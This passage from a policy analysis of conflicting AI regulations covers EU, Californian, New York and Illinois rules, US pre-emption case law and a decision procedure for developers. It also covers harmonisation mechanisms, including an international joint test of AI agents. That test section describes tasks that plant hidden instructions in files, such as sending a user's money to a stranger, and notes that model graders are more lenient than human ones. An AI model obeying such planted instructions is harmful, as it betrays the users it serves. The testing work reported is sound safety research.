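For a typical breach, the maximum European penalty is about 600 times the Californian one, before converting currencies, so a company that ranked rules by maximum penalty would nearly always put the EU first. In the earlier example of an agent that hid its intrusion from the start, the New York and Illinois reports were due on day 3 and the European one on day 5. A team that finished the European report first could miss two deadlines it could easily have met.

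Maximum fines are also a poor guide to harm. A large company could owe more for an incomplete document in Europe than for failing to report a deadly incident in California. People can go to prison for making abuse images or breaking export controls, and prison time can't be converted into money.

A developer can use the size of a penalty to decide how much legal review a decision needs. But a developer that uses penalties to choose which duty to ignore is treating California's $1 million penalty as a fee for breaking the law.

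### Severity and reversibility of harm

The remaining candidate rule is to choose the course whose harm is less severe and easier to reverse. This rule fits the cases on weights and dangerous test details well, and explains why incident reports should go out early. But developers can't decide by reversibility alone.

Suppose a developer discovers how to defeat a safeguard that several companies use. Those companies' customers lose $5 million each month that the companies don't know about it. Publishing the method would warn everyone at once, but would have a 10 percent chance of causing $200 million in damage. Waiting two months for repairs would cost $10 million, while publishing immediately would cost $20 million on average, so the developer should wait. If the chance of damage were only 1 percent, publishing would cost $2 million on average, and waiting would be worse even though it is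 easier to reverse. A private warning would be better than either if the developer could reach every affected company.

Estimates of harm are uncertain, and the company making them often has a stake in the answer. If a developer could break any law by predicting a better outcome, it would have almost no legal duties. Harm is therefore a better guide to choosing among lawful actions, or between two laws that cannot both be obeyed, than to deciding whether to obey the law.

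### How American courts decide

US courts start by asking whether it is possible to comply with both rules, much like the joint-compliance test. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court compared two tests of avocado ripeness. Federal rules used picking dates, sizes and weights, while California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Some Florida avocados passed the federal test but failed California's. The Court saw "no inevitable collision", because growers could meet both standards by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

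But the Court ordered a new trial on the growers' claim that California was unreasonably burdening trade between states. xAI made a similar claim against Colorado's original AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). A state law can therefore pass the joint-compliance test and still fail on other constitutional grounds.

*PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) had the opposite outcome. Two women had taken a generic digestive drug for several years and developed a severe movement disorder. They sued the manufacturers under state law for not giving a stronger warning. Federal rules required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers couldn't change it on their own.

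The women argued that the companies should at least have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, for help. The Court held that the test was whether a company could "independently do" what state law required. A company that needs an agency's special permission can't, so federal law displaced the state claims. In 2009, the Court had allowed a similar claim against a brand-name manufacturer because that company could strengthen its label without waiting for approval.

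*PLIVA* shows that the rule with legal priority is not necessarily the safer one. The state duty would have produced a stronger warning, but the other rule overrode it because that rule was federal.

*PLIVA* also matters when a developer needs a government's permission to comply. Suppose Congress prohibited developers from giving test transcripts to a state without the Commerce Department's approval, and California required the transcripts. Under *PLIVA*, the possibility of approval wouldn't remove the conflict, so federal law would prevail. The developer should still apply, because approval would resolve the conflict without a lawsuit.

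The Supreme Court's ruling in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* supports testing whether a developer can meet both standards on the assumption that it stays in the market. A lower court had allowed a state claim against a generic drug manufacturer because the company could have avoided the conflict with federal law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and ruled that federal law displaced the claim.

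None of these cases settles a clash with foreign law, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme only over state law. The closest guide is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court*, from 1987. After a French-built aircraft crashed in Iowa, three people sued the manufacturers, which wanted to withhold evidence because a French law prohibited them from supplying it. The Supreme Court held that such a law doesn't take away an American court's power to order the evidence. The Court said judges should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it can be obtained another way, and each country's interests.

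A developer can't rely on foreign law as a complete excuse, but it can use these factors to argue for a narrower order. If an American court demanded logs containing Europeans' personal data, the developer could offer a smaller sample, remove the names or point to the same evidence in American records. A European authority wouldn't have to apply the American test, so the developer might still have to justify the disclosure to that authority afterwards.

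### Attempts to displace state AI laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by saying so in a statute. Courts can also infer pre-emption if nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress meant to leave the states no role. The president can't pre-empt state laws alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observed on 29 November that the main attempts at pre-emption in the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

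The order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It doesn't suspend any state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, before a state law is suspended, the Commerce Department must refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

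The Justice Department based its complaint on equal protection when it joined xAI's case against Colorado, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). So even a victory would not have established that federal AI policy outranks state law.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It said states shouldn't regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but could keep enforcing general child-protection laws, as Biometric Update reported in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption would need support from both parties.

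Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act in June. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an AI safety group, as saying that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

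In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judged it harmful overall because of its broad pre-emption of state law. No existing pre-emption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can reliably predict which state laws a court would strike down. Bullock thought it would be reasonable to replace only the states' rules on transparency, audits and incidents, if Congress adopted strong federal versions.

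The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, came closer to that. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but a court might read "new" as covering only laws that states pass later.

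None of these proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

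On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The summary calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January.

Floor pre-emption is easy to apply to deadlines. If the federal deadline were five days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be pre-empted. Disclosure rules would be harder. A state rule that required developers to publish more about failed safeguards would protect people who rely on that information, but it might also help attackers. Congress would have to say who decides which law is more protective, and by what measure.

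Morrison Foerster notes that the states' provisions for accepting equivalent federal rules may also make implied pre-emption less likely, because they would ease conflicts with a future federal statute.

A developer should comply with SB 53 now and prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January. It should not dismantle its compliance work just because a bill to pre-empt state laws looks likely to pass. Even under the June draft, pre-emption would have ended after three years, and the developer might then have had to rebuild that work.

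### A decision procedure

No single rule handles all eight cases, but a developer can use several of them in a fixed order.

1. Confirm that each rule applies. Check the model, the place, the date and the company's size, and whether the demand is an order or a request.
2. Look for an action that satisfies every applicable rule. Consider redaction, separate versions and doing things in a different order.
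3. If there is no such action, ask the authorities for an exemption, a licence or a written interpretation. Tell each authority about the other's demand.
4. If they won't help, obey binding law ahead of voluntary standards. Between binding rules in one legal system, follow the higher, later or more specific one.
5. If binding rules from separate legal systems still conflict, choose the course whose harm is less severe and easier to reverse.
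6. Record the decision and publish the reasons, leaving out only what is dangerous or legally protected.

A developer should look for a way to follow every rule before ranking them, because if it immediately gives priority to the law, it may drop a voluntary safeguard that it could have kept. Several actions may satisfy every rule, especially when the rules are in tension. The developer should then compare the likely harms and benefits of those actions instead of picking the cheapest.

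A developer that asks the authorities about a conflict between standards should set a date for their answer, so that it can't use the lack of a reply as an excuse for doing nothing. In an emergency, the developer has to act first. If its agent is inside a hospital's network, it should disconnect the agent and warn the hospital before comparing statutes.

### Two cases with different outcomes

We start with the biology finding and assume that the model and the company are large enough for SB 53 to apply, and that the company has signed the EU Code. NIST's draft guidance applies only if the company chooses to follow it.

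The company can satisfy all three rules without an exemption by dividing the finding into layers. It records what it removed and publicly explains why.

In the hypothetical clash from the case on foreign testers, the Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using a model, while the AI Office demands access for its own staff. The developer should treat both demands as binding, despite the doubts about Commerce's legal authority.

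If the AI Office won't appoint American experts and Commerce won't license named European officials, the developer has to compare the harms, because neither legal system outranks the other.

The developer should obey the American order for now and offer the AI Office access to the model as soon as the order ends. European officials would probably handle the model responsibly, but if one of them obtained exploit code, the developer couldn't take it back. Refusing access costs the AI Office time, but it can partly make that up later. The delay exposes European users to little additional risk because the American order has also taken the model away from them. By refusing, the developer would still be breaking EU law and might have to pay a fine.

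The developer should act differently if the order barred only the AI Office's staff while European customers kept using the model. Refusing the office access would then leave those customers exposed to a risk that nobody had checked, so the developer should suspend the model in Europe until the office can test it.

### Choosing convenient rules

A company could use this procedure to justify whatever it already wanted to do. It might interpret an inconvenient rule narrowly, declare too soon that it cannot meet every standard, or exaggerate the danger of publishing an embarrassing result. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms.

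Under a fixed order, a company can compare harms only after it has looked for a way to satisfy both standards and asked the authorities. It should also have to prove that satisfying both is impossible by listing the options it tried and why each failed. High cost isn't enough, because paying for a second version or a longer review is still a way to comply.

Outsiders can look for patterns across a developer's decisions. Suppose a developer has recorded 12 conflicts and chosen the cheaper course in 11 of them. The cheaper course might have been right each time, but an auditor should examine those 11 closely. The developer can make this check more reliable by writing down how it will classify rules and harms before it knows which answer will save money. An external evaluator should also see the unredacted records, since the public version may omit facts that count against the developer.

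A company that follows a procedure will still have some discretion, but less than one that ranks rules case by case. If it publishes its decision, regulators and critics at least have something specific to challenge.

### Refusing a lawful order

The procedure puts binding law ahead of voluntary standards, but an order can be lawful and still be wrong to obey. For example, a government might lawfully order a developer to switch off its biological-weapons filters for thousands of unvetted users. Even if a court later cancelled the order, those users would still have what they had learned.

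A developer should consider refusing an order only when obeying it would cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm and a court couldn't suspend the order in time. It should refuse openly, explain its reasons to the authority, accept the legal penalty and keep obeying other orders. These conditions resemble a common philosophical account of civil disobedience, in which people break a law publicly and accept the consequences. Pretending to comply while leaving the filters on would be much harder to defend, because officials would be relying on false information and nobody could check the developer's judgement.

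Orders to stop doing something will rarely meet these conditions. The June directive interrupted Anthropic's safety work, but the company could restart its models when the order ended. An order to remove a safeguard, publish dangerous weights or hide an ongoing attack from its victims is more likely to qualify.

The democratic argument against refusing to obey a law is strong. Voters can replace a government but not a company's board, and a developer that ignored every law it disliked would be taking power that nobody gave it. The threshold for refusal should therefore be very high, but a company doesn't have to help cause a catastrophe because a law requires it. If the company refuses openly, the state is still free to prosecute it.

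Better procedures for issuing orders would give developers fewer reasons to defy them. Bullock criticised the June directive for giving Anthropic no due process. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

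## Ways of bringing standards into line

Regulators and standards bodies can spare developers some of these decisions by bringing their rules closer together. The ways of doing this differ in what the parties share and whether the result has legal force.

| Mechanism | What the parties share | Legal effect | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tables | Vocabulary | None | Duplicated records |
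| Joint tests | Test methods | None | Different results caused by different methods |
| Common reporting forms | Questions | None | Duplicated public disclosures |
| Substituted compliance | One rule in place of two | Following one rule satisfies the other | Duplicated duties, and clashes of detail between similar rules |
| Shared audits | One auditor's report | Each regulator decides how to use it | Repeated inspections |

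### Tables that match NIST to ISO

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one standard to the closest parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page links to about a dozen that connect its AI Risk Management Framework to other texts, including guidelines from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Outsiders wrote most of these crosswalks, including Microsoft, which supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

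NIST staff check that each table reflects the NIST framework accurately, but listing a table doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other standard or that either document fully covers the other. The tables also have no legal status, so a company can't use one to claim the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard.

NIST asks a company to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. In the fairness row, NIST's copy of the ISO table matches this to two ISO provisions, one on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and groups and one on assessing its impact on society. If the company with the hiring tool wrote only an impact assessment and didn't compare any scores, it might satisfy the ISO provisions and still lack the measurements NIST asks for.

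The table also contains mistakes. It labels ISO provision B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it lists one NIST outcome twice with different ISO matches. Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so some matches may not fit the published standard.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Two government institutes can give the same model different scores because they prompt it differently or use different graders. The model could then pass in one country and fail in another even though both set the same limit. The institutes can prevent this by agreeing on testing methods.

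The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has worked on bringing standards into line since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before the network's first meeting. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the pilot as a proof of concept.

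The third exercise tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could mistakenly leak a password or write to the wrong person.

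Human annotators decided whether the agent had handled each task safely. The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some cases if it couldn't use the tools, so these figures don't measure safety alone. Canada's institute found that the smaller model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. The institute suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

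Two other models graded the same transcripts. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the human grades on 15 to 36 percent of the 156 tasks, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 percent. The models usually graded more leniently, so an institute that relied on them could pass an agent that human graders would fail.

In the second half, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises and varied one setting at a time. The choice of exercises affected the success rate most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made little difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results, though the main analysis and the summary of findings differ on which one.

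The testers also found faults in their own tests. On one set of exercises, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator that relied on the uncorrected scores would have underestimated what the models could do.

The exercise was meant to show which methods the institutes need to agree on, and it is much better evidence about that than about the safety of particular models. The evidence about safety is weak because Seah and colleagues don't name the models and the results on fraud and leaks come from a single run.

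### The network's first guide

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. It builds on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, and notes that the EU Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An outside evaluator can therefore use one method for American and European clients.

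The agreement is narrow. The guide leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. It would have been little help with the red-team biology test described earlier. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will give particular attention to agents next.

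Shared methods also don't require any authority to accept another's results. The network dropped "Safety" from its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, NIST (2026) announced that the US testing centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. The White House's September request to keep new models from the British institute shows that a shared method helps little when governments disagree about who may test them.

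### The OECD's reporting form

In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At their request, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, created a form for companies to report how they follow the code. The form launched in February 2025, and the OECD publishes the answers.

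In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) explains that its seven themes cover the code's 11 actions. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so a reader can count how many companies report a practice and see how each one carries it out. Companies submitted 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. The new version was designed to attract smaller companies and those that only use AI, so the increase doesn't show that more frontier developers are reporting.

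*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports a comparison of the form with the EU's AI Act and the Code by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The comparison found that 80 percent of the form's questions concern matters covered by the Act or the Code, but only 58 percent of those, or about 46 percent of all the questions, align strongly or partly.

A developer can reuse some of its European paperwork, such as its account of how it identifies risks, in the OECD's reporting form for the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct. It has to edit that material first, because the form is public and the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice is confidential. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD doesn't treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. The form will reduce duplication only if authorities accept it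 in place of their own questions, and until then it adds to developers' paperwork.

### Substituted compliance in three states

Under substituted compliance, an authority accepts compliance with another authority's equivalent rule. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all allow this for federal standards. Morrison Foerster describes the same basic procedure in each:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
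2. The developer chooses to follow that federal standard and files a declaration with the state.
3. The state then treats the developer as meeting its own requirement for as long as the developer meets the federal one. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

In California and New York this covers only incident reports. Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and independent audits.

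Suppose Congress sets a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and all three states designate it as an alternative to their own. A developer that chooses the federal standard can send one report instead of four, but it gives up the states' longer deadlines. If it reports after 60 hours, it has broken New York law, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. It might also face a federal penalty, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

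The procedure could also give voluntary guidance legal force. If a NIST document on incident reporting were strict enough, a state could designate it, and a developer that chose to follow it could then be penalised for departing from it.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster wrote in September as if states had yet to do so, and Congress had not passed a frontier AI law for them to designate.

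None of the three laws has a similar procedure for European rules. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have accepted compliance with the EU's safety and security requirements, according to Modulos' *Global standards for AI governance* (2026), a software vendor's blog post from April. But Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July. A developer that has signed the EU Code therefore still has to comply with each state's law separately, though it can reuse its evidence.

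Substituted compliance works well for duplicated duties and for small differences between rules with the same aim. It is least useful in a strict conflict, where the authorities often want opposite things. A federal ban on giving test transcripts to states would not be "substantially equivalent" to a state law requiring them, so the state couldn't accept compliance with the ban in place of compliance with its own law.

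### One audit for five medical device regulators

Medical device regulators have shared audits for about a decade. The members of the Medical Device Single Audit Program are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and the EU is an observer. The members ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and began full operation in 2017.

The regulators jointly approve and supervise private auditing companies. A manufacturer hires one of them to check its quality management system against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices, and against the extra requirements of each member country where it sells. The auditor grades every fault from 1 to 5 by seriousness and must warn the regulators quickly about the worst ones. Audits take place every year in a three-year cycle.

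Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. The American regulator, the FDA, accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. Since 2019, Canada has required most manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices to have a certificate from the programme. Participation grew from a few hundred sites in the pilot to several thousand, largely because of the Canadian requirement rather than the benefits of joining voluntarily.

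This is good evidence that regulators can rely on each other's auditors while still making their own decisions, but participation figures don't measure injuries, so they can't show whether devices became safer. Small manufacturers complained about the price of the shared audit, and Canada eased the transition for them.

A single audit program for AI would start from a weaker position than the one for medical devices. The medical device standard, ISO 13485, was 18 years old when that program's pilot began. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, and Europe has written a different standard for its own law. There are also fewer AI audits to combine, and one report wouldn't cover both the compliance audit that Illinois requires and the model evaluation in the EU Code.

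Even so, AI regulators could copy the programme's structure of a common core with national additions. For example, one auditor could check a developer's incident procedures once, then add a page on each jurisdiction's deadlines. This would remove repeated inspections, but it couldn't resolve a strict conflict, because the auditor could only report that the developer was unable to meet both rules.

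### Three proposals from November 2026

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

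The promise to share alerts could help in a case like the Medicare portal breach, where no AI law required OpenAI to warn Australia. But the promise has no deadline, so a company that took 29 days to write to the affected agency could say it had kept it.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A treaty would be the most direct way to remove strict conflicts between countries, because each could agree to change its own law. But a year is very short for a treaty, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to finish the work.

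Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international agency to harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips, which would give governments a strong reason to join. This would require the United States and its allies, which control much of the chip supply chain, to agree to restrict exports in this way. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to establish. Belfield thought the agency could grow out of the network of AI institutes, but the network has since concentrated on measurement.

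In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

States could designate a federal law of this kind, at least for the requirements that matched their own. The power to block training would probably not strictly conflict with European law, since no European rule requires a company to train a model. But Amodei runs a company that such a law would regulate, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand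 delays more easily than a small one. But it doesn't show that the measures are wrong, and a law that covered only the largest developers would mostly avoid putting small ones at a disadvantage.

### Weak rules, early lock-in and a few companies

When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the parties tend to settle on what the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose five countries want agents to pass at least 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of a shared safety test. The only minimum that all five accept is 50. The other four can keep their stricter minimums if 50 is a floor, but their people will be less safe if it replaces those minimums. Authorities should therefore agree first on definitions, forms and test methods, and replace national limits only when the common limit is strict enough.

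Agreeing too early can make a flawed standard binding. If the institutes had immediately made their joint hacking test a binding standard, developers would have had to pass a test with a misnamed file in it. Agreeing too late is also risky, because separate groups may build products and procedures around incompatible rules and then refuse to change them.

Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026) found signs of that second problem. Published in August, it counted 18 AI security initiatives, at least six of which had started since April. Seven worked on the security of AI agents, but no shared working group connected them. Six of those seven were broadly Western and often had the same corporate backers, so they could coordinate if they chose to. The seventh was China's state standards programme. CX Today's *AI cybersecurity needs collective defense but multiplying alliances risk confusing enterprise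 buyers* adds that companies buying security products may not know which initiative to follow.

Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count of initiatives also depends on choices about what to include. For example, it leaves out a project to train open models because that project aims to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Another researcher might count 15 initiatives or 25, but would probably still find overlap in the work on agents. Zenity recommends a small industry body that would track who is working on what, without setting standards itself. That seems worth trying because it would cost little and wouldn't bind anyone.

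Google and Microsoft each take part in 10 of these 18 groups, and Anthropic in 8. Microsoft also wrote the table that matches NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Such companies know the technology well, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. But they also benefit from rules that match what they already do.

A company's membership in a group doesn't prove that it controls the group, though. Zenity notes that one alliance of more than 100 companies excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several of the newest initiatives haven't published a list of members. Each group could make its members' influence easier to judge by publishing its membership list, drafts and votes.

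### State laws as experiments

CSIS argues that differences between state laws are useful because the states act as "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. The strictest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before it passed, and New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. Illinois, however, later required independent audits.

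This history shows which rules legislators and companies would accept, but not which rules prevent harm. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody knows whether its shutdown requirement would have worked. If Congress copied the provisions that survived, it would mainly be adopting what was politically acceptable in the states.

The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, could provide better evidence. Auditors may find that developers break their own frameworks in ways that California's disclosure rules didn't reveal. It will be hard to separate the effects of the two laws, because the same large developers are subject to both and may change their behaviour everywhere. Researchers could still compare what each company disclosed before its first audit with what the auditor found, unless a federal law replaces the audit duty before 2028.
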